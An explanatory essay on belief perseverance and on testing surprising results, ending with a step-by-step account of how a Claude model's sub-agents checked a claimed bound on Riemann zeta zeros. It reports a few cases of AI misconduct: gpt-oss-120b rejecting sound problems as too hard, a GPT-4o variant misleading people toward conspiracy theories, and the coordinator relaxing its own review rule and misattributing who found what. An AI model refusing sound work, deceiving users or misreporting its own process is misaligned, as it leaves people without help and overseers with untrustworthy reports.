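Better information helped GPT-5.5 Pro judge the wrong solution. When Schmitt and colleagues showed it that solution alone, it asked for only minor revisions. It asked for major revisions after seeing the mathematicians' own solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim had no proof. New critics also helped on another problem. A critic that had followed the work from round to round accepted an incomplete proof seven times, while new critics rejected it every time.

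An AI system can refuse many problems and still miss errors in others. In the mechanics study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten of the 30 flawed problems but also 14 of the 30 sound ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. In the October 2026 batch of First Proof, the system Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, and only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct.

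Suppose a model reviews 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones, and accepts 80 of the correct ones and 20 of the flawed ones. Telling the model to be more cautious might change those numbers to 60 and 8, and telling it to be bolder might change them to 92 and 40. Each instruction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To accept 95 correct proofs and only 2 flawed ones, the model would need a better way to distinguish them, such as a proof assistant.

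## Why people keep beliefs after the evidence changes

People also misjudge surprising results, partly because they keep beliefs even after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. Psychologists call this belief perseverance and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by giving people false evidence and then telling them it was false.

### Scores that meant nothing

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Each participant read 25 pairs of suicide notes and tried to pick the real note in each pair. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 right and others only 10, regardless of their answers. The experimenters later explained that they had assigned the scores at random.

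After this debriefing, the two groups should have rated themselves about equally, since only chance separated them. But the participants with high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their false impressions of the participants. Pride or embarrassment about one's own score therefore can't be the whole explanation.

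### How explaining a finding entrenches it

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested whether people keep a discredited belief because they have thought of reasons for it. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw how each had answered a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. The experimenters had invented both cases.

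In the second of two experiments, a third of the 60 students wrote an explanation of the pattern before learning that the cases were invented. Another third learned this without having written anything, and the rest weren't told. All the students then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. The table shows the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. A positive number means a student linked risk-taking with success.

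| What happened after students read the cases | Successful firefighter took risks | Successful firefighter was cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

About 84% of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 45% among those who had not. Each group had only ten students. The effect of explaining was statistically significant on two of the three measures of belief and on all three combined, but on the third measure it was too small to rule out chance.

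The students understood the debriefing but thought it irrelevant, because the relationship they had found seemed true anyway. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that they could never convince anybody of the opposite relationship, which half the sample had just come to believe.

Students found plausible explanations for whichever relationship they saw. If people can explain a claim about as easily when it is false as when it is true, being able to explain it is barely evidence for it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A mathematician who has often told a class why a conjecture ought to be true has done much the same thing as those students, and should give the reasons little weight unless they would have been hard to find for a false conjecture.

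### Mixed evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper examined how people respond to evidence on both sides of a question. They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't, along with criticisms and replies.

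Supporters of the death penalty rated the research behind the favorable study 1.5 on a scale from −8 to 8, and the research behind the unfavorable study −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

The first finding has held up better than the second. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got ratings of the two studies very similar to the original ones. Participants again said they had become more extreme. But the original experiment gave everyone the same mixed evidence, so it had no control group, and it asked people how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. According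 to Guess and Coppock, no replication that made this comparison has found that the two sides moved apart.

They also randomly assigned other people to read different combinations of studies. Among those with moderate initial views, each study that supported deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about 0.24. People judged evidence they disliked more harshly, but still moved slightly toward it.

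Someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts it, just as a reader should suspect a calculation that contradicts an established theorem. But they should then look for the flaw, and if they find one, they should disregard the study rather than count it as support for their belief.

### What reduces the effect

In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty studies and gave some students an extra instruction. Telling students to consider the opposite reduced bias much more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. To consider the opposite, students asked themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if exactly the same method had produced the other result. The effect on how students rated the studies is more reliable than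 the effect on their opinions, because the measure of opinion change had the weakness that Guess and Coppock later pointed out.

The instruction probably works because it replaces a vague aim with a specific task. For example, a reviewer who finds an AI-written disproof too compressed can ask whether an equally compressed proof of the conjecture would have seemed acceptable. In *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, Anderson studied a related remedy in which people who have explained one relationship also explain its opposite. If an explanation sustains a discredited belief, a competing explanation should weaken that belief.

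Telling people about belief perseverance can help too. Ross and colleagues found that an ordinary debriefing about the false scores wasn't enough, but a discussion of how false impressions survive generally corrected participants' views of themselves.

A recent experiment shows that a thorough correction can remove a new belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the model had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it began. Unlike the firefighter debriefing, this correction gave arguments against the belief as well as withdrawing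 those for it. Someone correcting a false result should also explain what is true instead, where that is known.

### The Monty Hall problem

Experts can hold on to a mistaken belief even when anyone can check the answer. In September 1990, a reader asked Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three.

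Suppose 300 contestants play and all switch. About 100 picked the car at first, and they lose. The other 200 or so picked a goat, so the host has to open the door with the other goat, and they win by switching to the remaining door, which hides the car.

The answer depends on the host always revealing a goat. If he opened one of the other two doors at random, he would reveal the car in about 100 of the 300 games. In the 200 games where he revealed a goat, switching would win only half the time. The published question didn't state this rule, so a few critics may have had a different problem in mind. But in the letters vos Savant printed, critics mostly argued that two closed doors must be equally likely to hide the car.

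Vos Savant received about 10,000 letters, nearly 1,000 of them from people with doctorates, and most of the writers told her she was wrong. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, asked her to confess her error but later apologized. Vos Savant invited school classes to play the game with cups and pennies, and she reported that almost everyone who wrote in after playing it agreed with her. Among members of the public who wrote in without trying it, agreement rose from 8% to 56%, and among writers from academic institutions it rose from 35% to 71%. These figures are rough because people choose whether to write to a columnist, but playing the game seems to have persuaded people more reliably than reading about it.

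Paul Erdős also rejected the answer. His friend, the mathematician Andrew Vázsonyi, recalled telling him about the problem in 1995. Erdős replied that switching could make no difference, and a diagram of the possible outcomes didn't change his mind. He reluctantly gave in when Vázsonyi ran a computer simulation, but he remained unhappy until the mathematician Ronald Graham gave him a reason he found satisfying.

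A simulation can quickly settle whether switching doors is better in the Monty Hall problem. If switching won only half the time, the chance of winning at least 67 games out of 100 would be about 1 in 2,000. Erdős was right that counting wins doesn't explain why switching is better, but he didn't need an explanation to know that his own answer was wrong.

### Quasicrystals and other resisted discoveries

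Scientists took longer to accept Dan Shechtman's diffraction pattern. He saw it on April 8, 1982, at the US National Bureau of Standards, in a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese. The pattern had fivefold symmetry, which periodic crystals can't have. If rotating a flat repeating lattice by an angle θ maps it onto itself, 2 cos θ must be a whole number. It is 0 for a quarter turn and 1 for a sixth of a turn, but about 0.62 for a fifth of a turn.

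Shechtman's group leader gave him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. A journal rejected a first paper, and he and three colleagues did not publish the discovery until November 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, maintained until his death in 1994 that the alloy contained ordinary crystals grown together at angles. This was a sensible first guess, because such twinned crystals can produce misleading patterns. But Shechtman had already checked very small regions of the alloy for twins and found none.

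Several other laboratories soon made the alloy from the published recipe and confirmed the pattern with electron microscopes. But many crystallographers trusted only X-ray measurements, which needed larger samples. Researchers had grown samples that large by 1987, and most of the remaining opposition then faded. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

The sociologist Bernard Barber collected earlier examples in a 1961 article in *Science*, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*. He argued that scientists resisted discoveries because of their existing theories, preferred methods and religious beliefs, and because of the standing of the person making the claim. In one case, a committee turned down a paper that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it. In another, the botanist Carl Nägeli dismissed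 Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which conflicted with the usual view and came from an unknown monk.

Barber's survey doesn't show how often resistance is a mistake, because he chose discoveries that turned out to be right. If scientists had resisted 1,000 claims and 990 of them were false, a survey like his would contain only the other ten. Barber cautioned that his examples don't show that scientists resist discoveries more often than they accept them.

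### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, a team of physicists called OPERA announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues refused to believe it. The team had timed neutrinos over the 730 kilometers from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner, a difference in speed of about 1 part in 40,000.

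The team had about 16,000 neutrino events from three years of data, and reported a result of six standard deviations. If the stated uncertainties were correct, a fluke that large would happen about once in a billion tries. They had looked for a mistake for months, and they asked others to help find one. In November, they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and got almost the same result.

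Other physicists had good reasons to doubt OPERA's result. A century of experiments, using many kinds of equipment, had supported the theory that nothing travels faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison wasn't decisive. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos traveling that fast would lose much of their energy on the way, and the neutrinos reaching Italy had not.

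In February 2012, the OPERA team reported two faults. A loose fiber-optic cable had delayed the timing signal, making the neutrinos appear more than 70 nanoseconds early, and a clock that ran slightly fast had partly offset the error. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same laboratory, then found that the neutrinos traveled at the speed of light, within the limits of measurement, and OPERA found the same after correcting the faults.

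The six standard deviations covered random variation and the errors the team had thought of, but not a cable that nobody knew was loose. Suppose the earlier evidence left a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos could travel this fast, and there was a 1% chance that a hidden fault would produce the same reading. A fault would then be about 10,000 times more likely than a real effect. The November repeat couldn't change those odds because it used the same cable and clock.

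### What separates these cases

The skeptics were confident in every case, so their confidence is no guide. How hard the check is to repeat is a better guide. Anyone with three cups could test vos Savant's answer in an afternoon. Making the alloy took a specialized laboratory, but many universities had one. Hardly anyone could send neutrinos through the Alps, so most physicists had to judge the result by what they already knew.

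The old beliefs also differed greatly in how well they were supported. Thousands of people thought the two remaining doors were equally likely to hide the prize, but they had all made the same mistake, so their number added almost no evidence. Crystallographers had examined many crystals, but most had formed under conditions unlike Shechtman's, and the crystallographers' theorem didn't cover his alloy. The evidence against faster-than-light neutrinos came from methods that had no cable, clock or assumption in common.

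If a check is easy and complete, the amount of support for the old belief hardly matters, because a skeptic can run the check. When a check is hard to run and the old belief has broad independent support, disbelief is reasonable until someone gets the same result with different equipment. Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals fell between these cases. His critics had good reason to doubt it in 1982, but much less once other laboratories had made the alloy and looked for twinned crystals.

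An AI-generated counterexample that fits on a page is like the Monty Hall problem, because people can check it themselves. A surprising effect that an AI finds in one laboratory's data is more like OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos, because the data could be wrong even if the AI analyzed it perfectly.

### Belief perseverance in language models

The closest test of how models respond to withdrawn evidence found that they often make the opposite mistake, changing an answer that is still right. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to pick the candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. In a typical case, candidate B had priority, and every model picked correctly at first. The user then withdrew B's priority. The models got 93.1% of cases right when the answer had to change, but only 46.7% when B also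 had the highest score and so was still the right answer.

When the first reason for a conclusion was withdrawn, the models tended to drop the conclusion without noticing that a second reason still supported it. Writing out brief reasoning raised accuracy in these cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tasks. The pattern varied by task. When tracking events in short stories, models did worse when the answer had to change (56.4%) than when it had to stay the same (64.5%). Because a model may overlook its remaining evidence, an overseer who finds a flaw in one of its two proofs of a result should ask about the other before accepting a retraction.

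Models can also stick to their earlier choices. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a similar tendency in AI agents that search the web. In *DERELAB* (2026), several models correctly labeled new information as weakening a conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed, much like the students who understood the debriefing but kept their theory.

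*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs by AI research agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of reasoning traces and changed their view because of a refutation in only 26%.

When a belief seems to outlast the evidence for it, the simpler explanation is sometimes that the evidence is still available. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one agent spread an invented claim among others and then left. The other agents' acceptance of the claim barely changed over the next five rounds. But the false articles stayed online and the agents kept their memories, so they still had evidence for the claim.

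It is often unclear how much a model should have changed its mind. *Martingale Score* (2025) addresses this with a rule from probability theory that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. Suppose that claims a model first rates as 70% likely end up at 80%, on average, after it has thought about them. The model could have said 80% at the start, so its reasoning tends to reinforce its first impression. The test doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

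Considering the opposite can help models too. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried only triples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so each test got a "yes" and didn't show that the guess was wrong. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule.

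Models made the same mistake. One kind of prompt asked them for a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and another asked for two complementary rules. These prompts raised the average success rate of models that reasoned at length from 42% to 56%. Among models that answered without such reasoning, the first prompt raised the average from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

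### Where the human explanation may not apply

People can remember an explanation after the evidence for it is withdrawn. A model's explanation stays in the conversation, where it may influence later answers in a similar way. But none of these experiments repeated the firefighter comparison by having only some models explain a finding before it was withdrawn. A user can also remove a model's explanation completely by starting a new conversation, which people can't do with their own memories.

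Models may show a human bias without sharing its cause. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models became more averse to losses after reading that people are, even when the text described this as a bias. A model that has read many accounts of stubborn experts might likewise imitate their stubbornness. Models have no known counterpart to the social pressures in Barber's survey, such as seniority and professional standing, but they may have learned to write like people who feel those pressures.

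A model can also return to an old belief after accepting evidence against it. Someone who checks the Jacobian counterexample will normally remember the next day that the conjecture is false. A model trained before July 2026 can check the counterexample and accept it, then describe the conjecture as open in a new conversation where it has no access to the first. This happens because the first conversation didn't change what the model learned in training, not because the model resisted the evidence.

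## Testing an unexpected result: the steps in order

An AI system that finds a surprising result can look for mistakes before reporting it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had improved a well-known bound in number theory, and published records of how the model tested the claim. The model predicted that the claim would be wrong but still tested it, in nine steps that another system could follow.

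### Zeros and the critical line

The Riemann zeta function takes one number, s, and returns another. When s is greater than 1, the output is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which is about 1.645 for s = 2. Mathematicians have extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and can be plotted as points on a plane.

A zero is an input for which the output is 0. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero lies in a vertical strip between the horizontal positions 0 and 1. The critical line runs up the middle of the strip, at 1/2. The lowest zero above the horizontal axis is on this line, at a height of about 14.13. Any zeros off the line would come in pairs, as mirror images on either side of it at the same height. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859, is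 that every zero in the strip is on the line.

Mathematicians who couldn't prove this for every zero tried to find what fraction of the zeros up to a given height must be on the line as the height increases. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that the fraction is at least 1/3, Brian Conrey passed 2/5 in 1989, and four mathematicians reached 5/12, or about 41.7%, in 2020. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raised the figure to 2/3, and to 67.25% with a refinement.

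That bound is out of date because Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so every zero in the critical strip lies on the critical line. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the 17-million-line Lean proof with several checkers.

### Where the claim came from

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. One instance, the coordinator, launched about 60 others as sub-agents, each of which saw only a written brief and the files listed in it. On the night of August 3, the coordinator asked sub-agent E2 to find an upper bound on the number of zeros off the critical line. E2 found that the proposed method gave no useful upper bound, but that a reversed version gave a lower bound on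 the number of zeros on the line.

The method uses the explicit formula, an exact relation between zeros and primes. E2 used it to build a matrix, a square table of numbers that it could calculate from primes without knowing where the zeros are. A matrix of this kind has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. For a range of heights containing 1,000 zeros, the argument runs roughly as follows:

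- The primes show that the eigenvalues add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 1,333. By a standard inequality, at least 1,000²/1,333, or about 750, of the eigenvalues are positive.
- Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. A pair off the line also accounts for at most one, although it uses up two zeros.
- With x pairs off the line, at most (1,000 − 2x) + x = 1,000 − x eigenvalues are positive. Since at least 750 are, x is at most 250, and at least 500 zeros are on the line.

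The next morning Sumner wrote "Push it to ⅔," and a second sub-agent found a better inequality. Roughly, each zero on the line adds at least 1 to the sum of squares, and each pair off it adds at least 4. If x pairs out of 1,000 zeros are off the line, then (1,000 − 2x) + 4x can't exceed 1,333. So 2x is at most 333, and at least 667 zeros are on the line.

### 1. State the claim and the record it would break

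E2 wrote its argument in a file for hostile reviewers. It claimed that at least half of the zeros are on the line, counting each location once and assuming nothing unproved. It listed the theorems it relied on and compared its claim with the record of 5/12.

This comparison can show that a claimed record isn't one. Some zeros might be repeated, as x = 0 is for x² but not for x, and a bound that counts them differently from the record may not beat it. Here the difference favored the claim, because counting repeated zeros more than once could only raise the number on the line.

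The comparison also shows how large the claimed improvement is. Going from 2/5 to 5/12 took mathematicians 31 years and added 1.7 percentage points. E2 claimed another 8.3 points from one night's work. Reviewers need to know exactly what the claim is before they can test it, although stating it doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

### 2. Write down the prior

Within three minutes of E2's report, the coordinator told Sumner that this was an extraordinary claim and "my prior is that it's wrong." Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the messages, in which the coordinator gave its reason: mathematicians had needed 80 years to reach 5/12.

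The coordinator gave no prior probability of success, but its own record suggested a low one. It found no partial proof among the 106 ideas that had survived an earlier session's tests. In the new session, nearly 30 sub-agents worked on the hypothesis without producing anything that the final paper used. A prior of around 1 in 100 would have been reasonable. Writing the prior down before the tests makes it harder to pretend afterward that success had always looked likely.

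The coordinator initially thought the claim was unlikely to be true, so it tested the claim rigorously. In the AES case, Claude had at first seen a similar expectation as a reason not to try.

A system should also reconsider its prior when the claim changes. The new figure, 2/3, was the same one Hugh Montgomery had derived in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The coordinator noted that the argument might have removed this assumption or might still rely on it implicitly, so it sent the stronger claim to new reviewers.

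### 3. List the likeliest faults

E2 ended its notes with a list of worries, the most serious first:

1. "Too strong to be new." The argument was short and used tools from the 1970s, so either someone had already published it or it contained an error that E2 couldn't see.
2. Errors at the edges of the range of heights might be larger than E2 had estimated.
3. One estimate became poor when the calculation used as many primes as the method allows. E2 suggested using slightly fewer and taking a limit.
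4. The smoothing of the test functions and the margins around the range looked routine.

E2 thought that only the first could invalidate the result. The coordinator suspected two other problems. A zero far outside the range might still add a full positive eigenvalue, no matter how small its effect on the matrix, and the calculation from primes might implicitly assume the Riemann hypothesis.

The most serious gap involved the smoothing, which E2 had listed last. E2 had assumed that converting between two sets of coordinates would barely affect the matrix, but the smoothing made this false. E2 had worked around the same kind of problem in a calculation earlier that night. A list like this mostly records what its author already suspects. It gives reviewers a place to start, but a system shouldn't become more confident just because it can't name a definite error.

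### 4. Give each fault to a separate hostile reviewer

Within ten minutes, the coordinator had launched three more sub-agents. It told each one to try to break a different part of the argument and forbade them to read one another's work. A reviewer asked only to "check the proof" may return just a general impression, so it helps to give each one a specific fault to look for.

Reviewer A tested whether distant zeros could produce a false result. It placed hundreds of artificial zeros around the edges of the range, all off the line, and the argument certified none of them. Reviewer B looked for a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis and found none. Reviewer C confirmed that each pair off the line supplies only one positive eigenvalue but counts as two zeros.

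All three reported that the part they had attacked survived. Reviewers A and B also separately noticed the false assumption about coordinates, which Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes as "the one real gap in the write-up." Reviewer A proposed dropping the conversion, since the number of positive eigenvalues doesn't depend on the coordinates. A fourth reviewer worked out the details, and the bound stayed the same. The paper's appendix mentions only technical approximations that the fourth reviewer repaired, so it makes the review look smoother than it was.

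The reviewers share E2's training, which limits how much their verdicts count. But two of them found a false statement that E2 had accepted, so the copies didn't all miss the same errors. Finding a real error also shows that a reviewer read closely, which a verdict of no errors can't show.

The coordinator broke one of its own rules at this stage. It had told Sumner it would order a fresh derivation if all three reviewers were satisfied, but it ordered one after only two verdicts. The third reviewer agreed, so no harm followed. But a system that relaxes its rules when early results look good will also relax them for some results that are false.

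### 5. Run control cases where the conclusion is false

An argument that implies there are zeros on the line when there are none must contain an error, even if no reviewer can find it. Suppose 100 artificial zeros form 50 pairs, all off the line. The matrix then has at most 50 positive eigenvalues. E2's formula doubles that number and subtracts the number of zeros, which correctly gives 0. Someone who forgot that each pair contains two zeros would report 50 zeros on the line.

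E2 ran controls like this before it reported back, and its formula never certified more zeros on the line than were actually on it. With every zero off the line, the results were between −504 and −44, which certify nothing. With 126 zeros on the line, a quarter of the total, they were between −129 and −115. With 504 genuine zeros, all on the line, they were between 127 and 307.

Reviewer C also tested the argument on Davenport–Heilbronn functions and Epstein zeta functions, which resemble the zeta function but have some zeros off the line. The argument again certified too few zeros. These functions are better controls for a claimed proof of the whole hypothesis than for a claim about half the zeros. A function with only a few zeros off the line has more than half of them on it, so the argument could pass by luck. A control for this claim must have less than half of its zeros on the line,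 as E2's artificial cases did.

These results should raise confidence more than another favorable review by a copy, because they depend less on a reviewer's opinion. Copies still chose the cases and wrote the code, so a shared misunderstanding could have affected both. E2's other numerical tests were weaker. They supported its constants, but every zero at those heights was already known to be on the line, so the tests couldn't have exposed an overly strong claim in the argument.

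### 6. Search for earlier publication

E2 had no network access, but it recalled that the closest work was probably by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. The reviewers found their 2024 paper and saw that its first theorem was essentially E2's calculation from primes. The coordinator had suspected that this step implicitly assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but the paper's proof doesn't.

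Another sub-agent read the related papers to find out why they hadn't reached E2's conclusion. Their proofs required every term in a certain sum to be positive. Zeros off the line can prevent this, so the papers assumed that all zeros were very close to the line. E2 counted positive eigenvalues instead and didn't need the assumption. The sub-agent also found that Enrico Bombieri had published part of the idea in 2000, and that Goldston and Suriajaya had described removing the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's argument as an open problem.

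This was probably the best evidence the copies gathered, because the 2024 theorem came from outside the model. The search also addressed E2's greatest worry by showing how experts could have missed a short argument. A search that only failed to find an earlier version would have been much weaker evidence, since the sub-agent might have used the wrong search terms.

The number of papers Claude searched is less certain because Anthropic's two accounts differ. According to the announcement, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that the finding was new. The longer account lists about 30 downloaded works for this result, and gives 54 as the number of further papers that sub-agents fetched for unrelated lines of work.

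### 7. Obtain a blind re-derivation

The coordinator gave one sub-agent only the statement of the calculation from primes. While proving it by two routes, the sub-agent also found that E2's assumption about coordinates was false.

For the two-thirds result, reviewer Y had to prove the new inequality before reading anything else. It concerns two symmetric matrices, P and Q. P has no negative eigenvalues and at most r positive ones, and Q has at most b positive ones. Then:

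r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of their squares. P comes from zeros on the line, and Q comes from pairs off the line. For 1,000 zeros with x pairs off the line, tr P + tr Q is about 1,000, tr P is at most 1,000 − 2x, and b is at most x. So the first three terms total at least 4,000 − 2(1,000 − 2x) − 4x = 2,000, whatever x is. Subtracting the sum of squares, 1,333, leaves 667 zeros on the line.

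Y wrote a proof in under two minutes, and the paper prints it. Y then tested the inequality on 100,000 random cases and several hundred designed to break it, and found no violation. Reviewer X, who also examined how the inequality is used, pointed out that multiplying both matrices by 10 changes the right-hand side but not r. The inequality therefore gives the right count only in fixed units, where an isolated simple zero on the line has an eigenvalue of 1.

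Telling a copy what to prove hints that a proof exists, so even a blind re-derivation isn't fully independent. One safeguard is to give other copies a false variant of the inequality. For example, replacing −4b with −3b makes the inequality fail when P is 0 and Q is the single number 2. If a copy "proves" the false variant, the copies' proofs of the real inequality deserve little weight.

Y put the chance that the two-thirds result was right at 93%. X put it at about 40%, although X was at least 99% sure of the inequality. Y had taken the earlier calculation from primes as given, whereas X had allowed for errors in it. An overseer who saw only "93%" would have been badly misled, so a reviewer should always state what its estimate assumes.

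### 8. Formalize the result

A proof in Lean can expose a gap that every copy of the model has missed, because Lean's kernel doesn't share the model's training. Before anyone outside the session had reviewed the argument, Claude first formalized the inequality for matrices. This part was the easiest to formalize but needed formalizing least, since reviewers within the session had already proved the inequality again. X's remaining doubt was almost entirely about the calculation from primes. A system with time to formalize only one part should choose the part it doubts most.

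Claude and Eric Easley of Anthropic later completed the formal proof. It proves the explicit formula and the other facts about primes, so the main results have no extra hypotheses, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The main theorem is that for any ε > 0, once T is large enough, at least a proportion 2/3 − ε of the zeros between heights T and 2T are on the line.

A reader still has to compare a few short definitions with the intended ones. For example, the Lean file counts zeros with functions that return 0 if a set is infinite. If a range of heights could contain infinitely many zeros, the count would be 0 and the theorem would be trivially true. The definition is safe because the strip has only finitely many zeros between any two heights.

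Claude also confirmed the main constants with 31 checks in a computer algebra program. These checks could catch a wrong fraction but didn't cover the error estimates, so they are a much weaker test than the Lean proof. Once someone has compared the definitions, the complete Lean proof should raise confidence more than all the copies' reviews combined.

### 9. Stop and hand the result to people

After ten separate passes, the coordinator judged that the two-thirds result was probably true but "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information." It asked for a human specialist in number theory.

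Adding more copies soon stops helping if they all miss some of the same errors. Suppose that 5% of false arguments contain an error that every copy misses, and that each copy misses any other error 30% of the time, independently of the other copies. One review then passes 33.5% of false arguments, three pass 7.6%, five pass 5.2% and ten pass 5.0%. If every correct argument passes, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 after one review to 19 after five, but only to 20 after ten.

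The table applies a prior of 1 in 100 to the whole procedure. Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios. The first four are guesses that bring the chance close to X's estimate of 40%, and the last assumes that one false claim in 1,000 gets through a complete formal proof and a careful reading of its statement.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1% |
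| Hostile reviewers find no fatal fault | 5 | 5% |
| Control cases come out right | 3 | 13% |
| The main input matches a published theorem | 3 | 31% |
| A copy derives the key steps blind | 1.5 | 41% |
| Lean accepts the full proof, and someone has read its statement | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The formal proof provides most of the reason to trust the result, but it makes sense to run the easier checks first. If reviewer A had found a counterexample, nobody would have needed to attempt a formal proof.

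Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, studied the argument and, according to Claude's revised paper dated August 11, rederived it independently. Conrey and Goldston, two outside experts, also read the paper. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford says the problem needed "a new real idea," which the result seems to provide. He adds that even an optimist would see no way for such methods to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts can therefore judge a result's importance and its place in earlier work as well as its correctness.

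### How much one success can show

Claude offers its advice on this procedure as "a sample of one." The published account also comes entirely from the model and its developer. Claude wrote the paper, the notes on the transcripts and the longer history, and no human wrote or edited the history's text. The logs omit the model's private reasoning, which leaves a 91-minute gap before the second sub-agent's first experiments.

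The coordinator credited the fourth reviewer with the repair that reviewer A had proposed, and the paper repeated the mistake. It also credited Y with a simplification that the second sub-agent had written. Claude found both errors by comparing the coordinator's summaries with the logs. An AI system should therefore save each reviewer's original report, because its own later summary may be wrong about who found what.

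Anthropic published this case because the result held up, so the case can't show how often a false result would pass the same steps. A fair test would put both sound and subtly flawed arguments through the procedure without telling the reviewers which were which. It could also drop one step at a time to show which ones matter.

### Believing, reporting and acting

A system can believe a result as soon as the evidence supports it. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how Claude should think and behave, encourages Claude to follow the evidence, to be willing to disagree with experts, and to keep its confidence in line with the evidence even when official scientific bodies take another view. The figures in the table imply that Claude should have thought the result more likely false than true before the full formal proof, and almost certainly true afterward.

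Reporting can begin much earlier, as long as the report makes clear how far the checks have gone. Before the first reviewers answered, the coordinator wrote to Sumner, "I am not telling you half the zeros are on the line." It explained that a sub-agent had produced an argument with that conclusion and named the places where the argument might fail. When Sumner later asked whether the draft paper proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, the coordinator replied that it did neither.

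OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A system that is 41% sure of a result should therefore say how unsure it is. After a complete formal check, it should state the result plainly, since hedging would make a right answer less useful.

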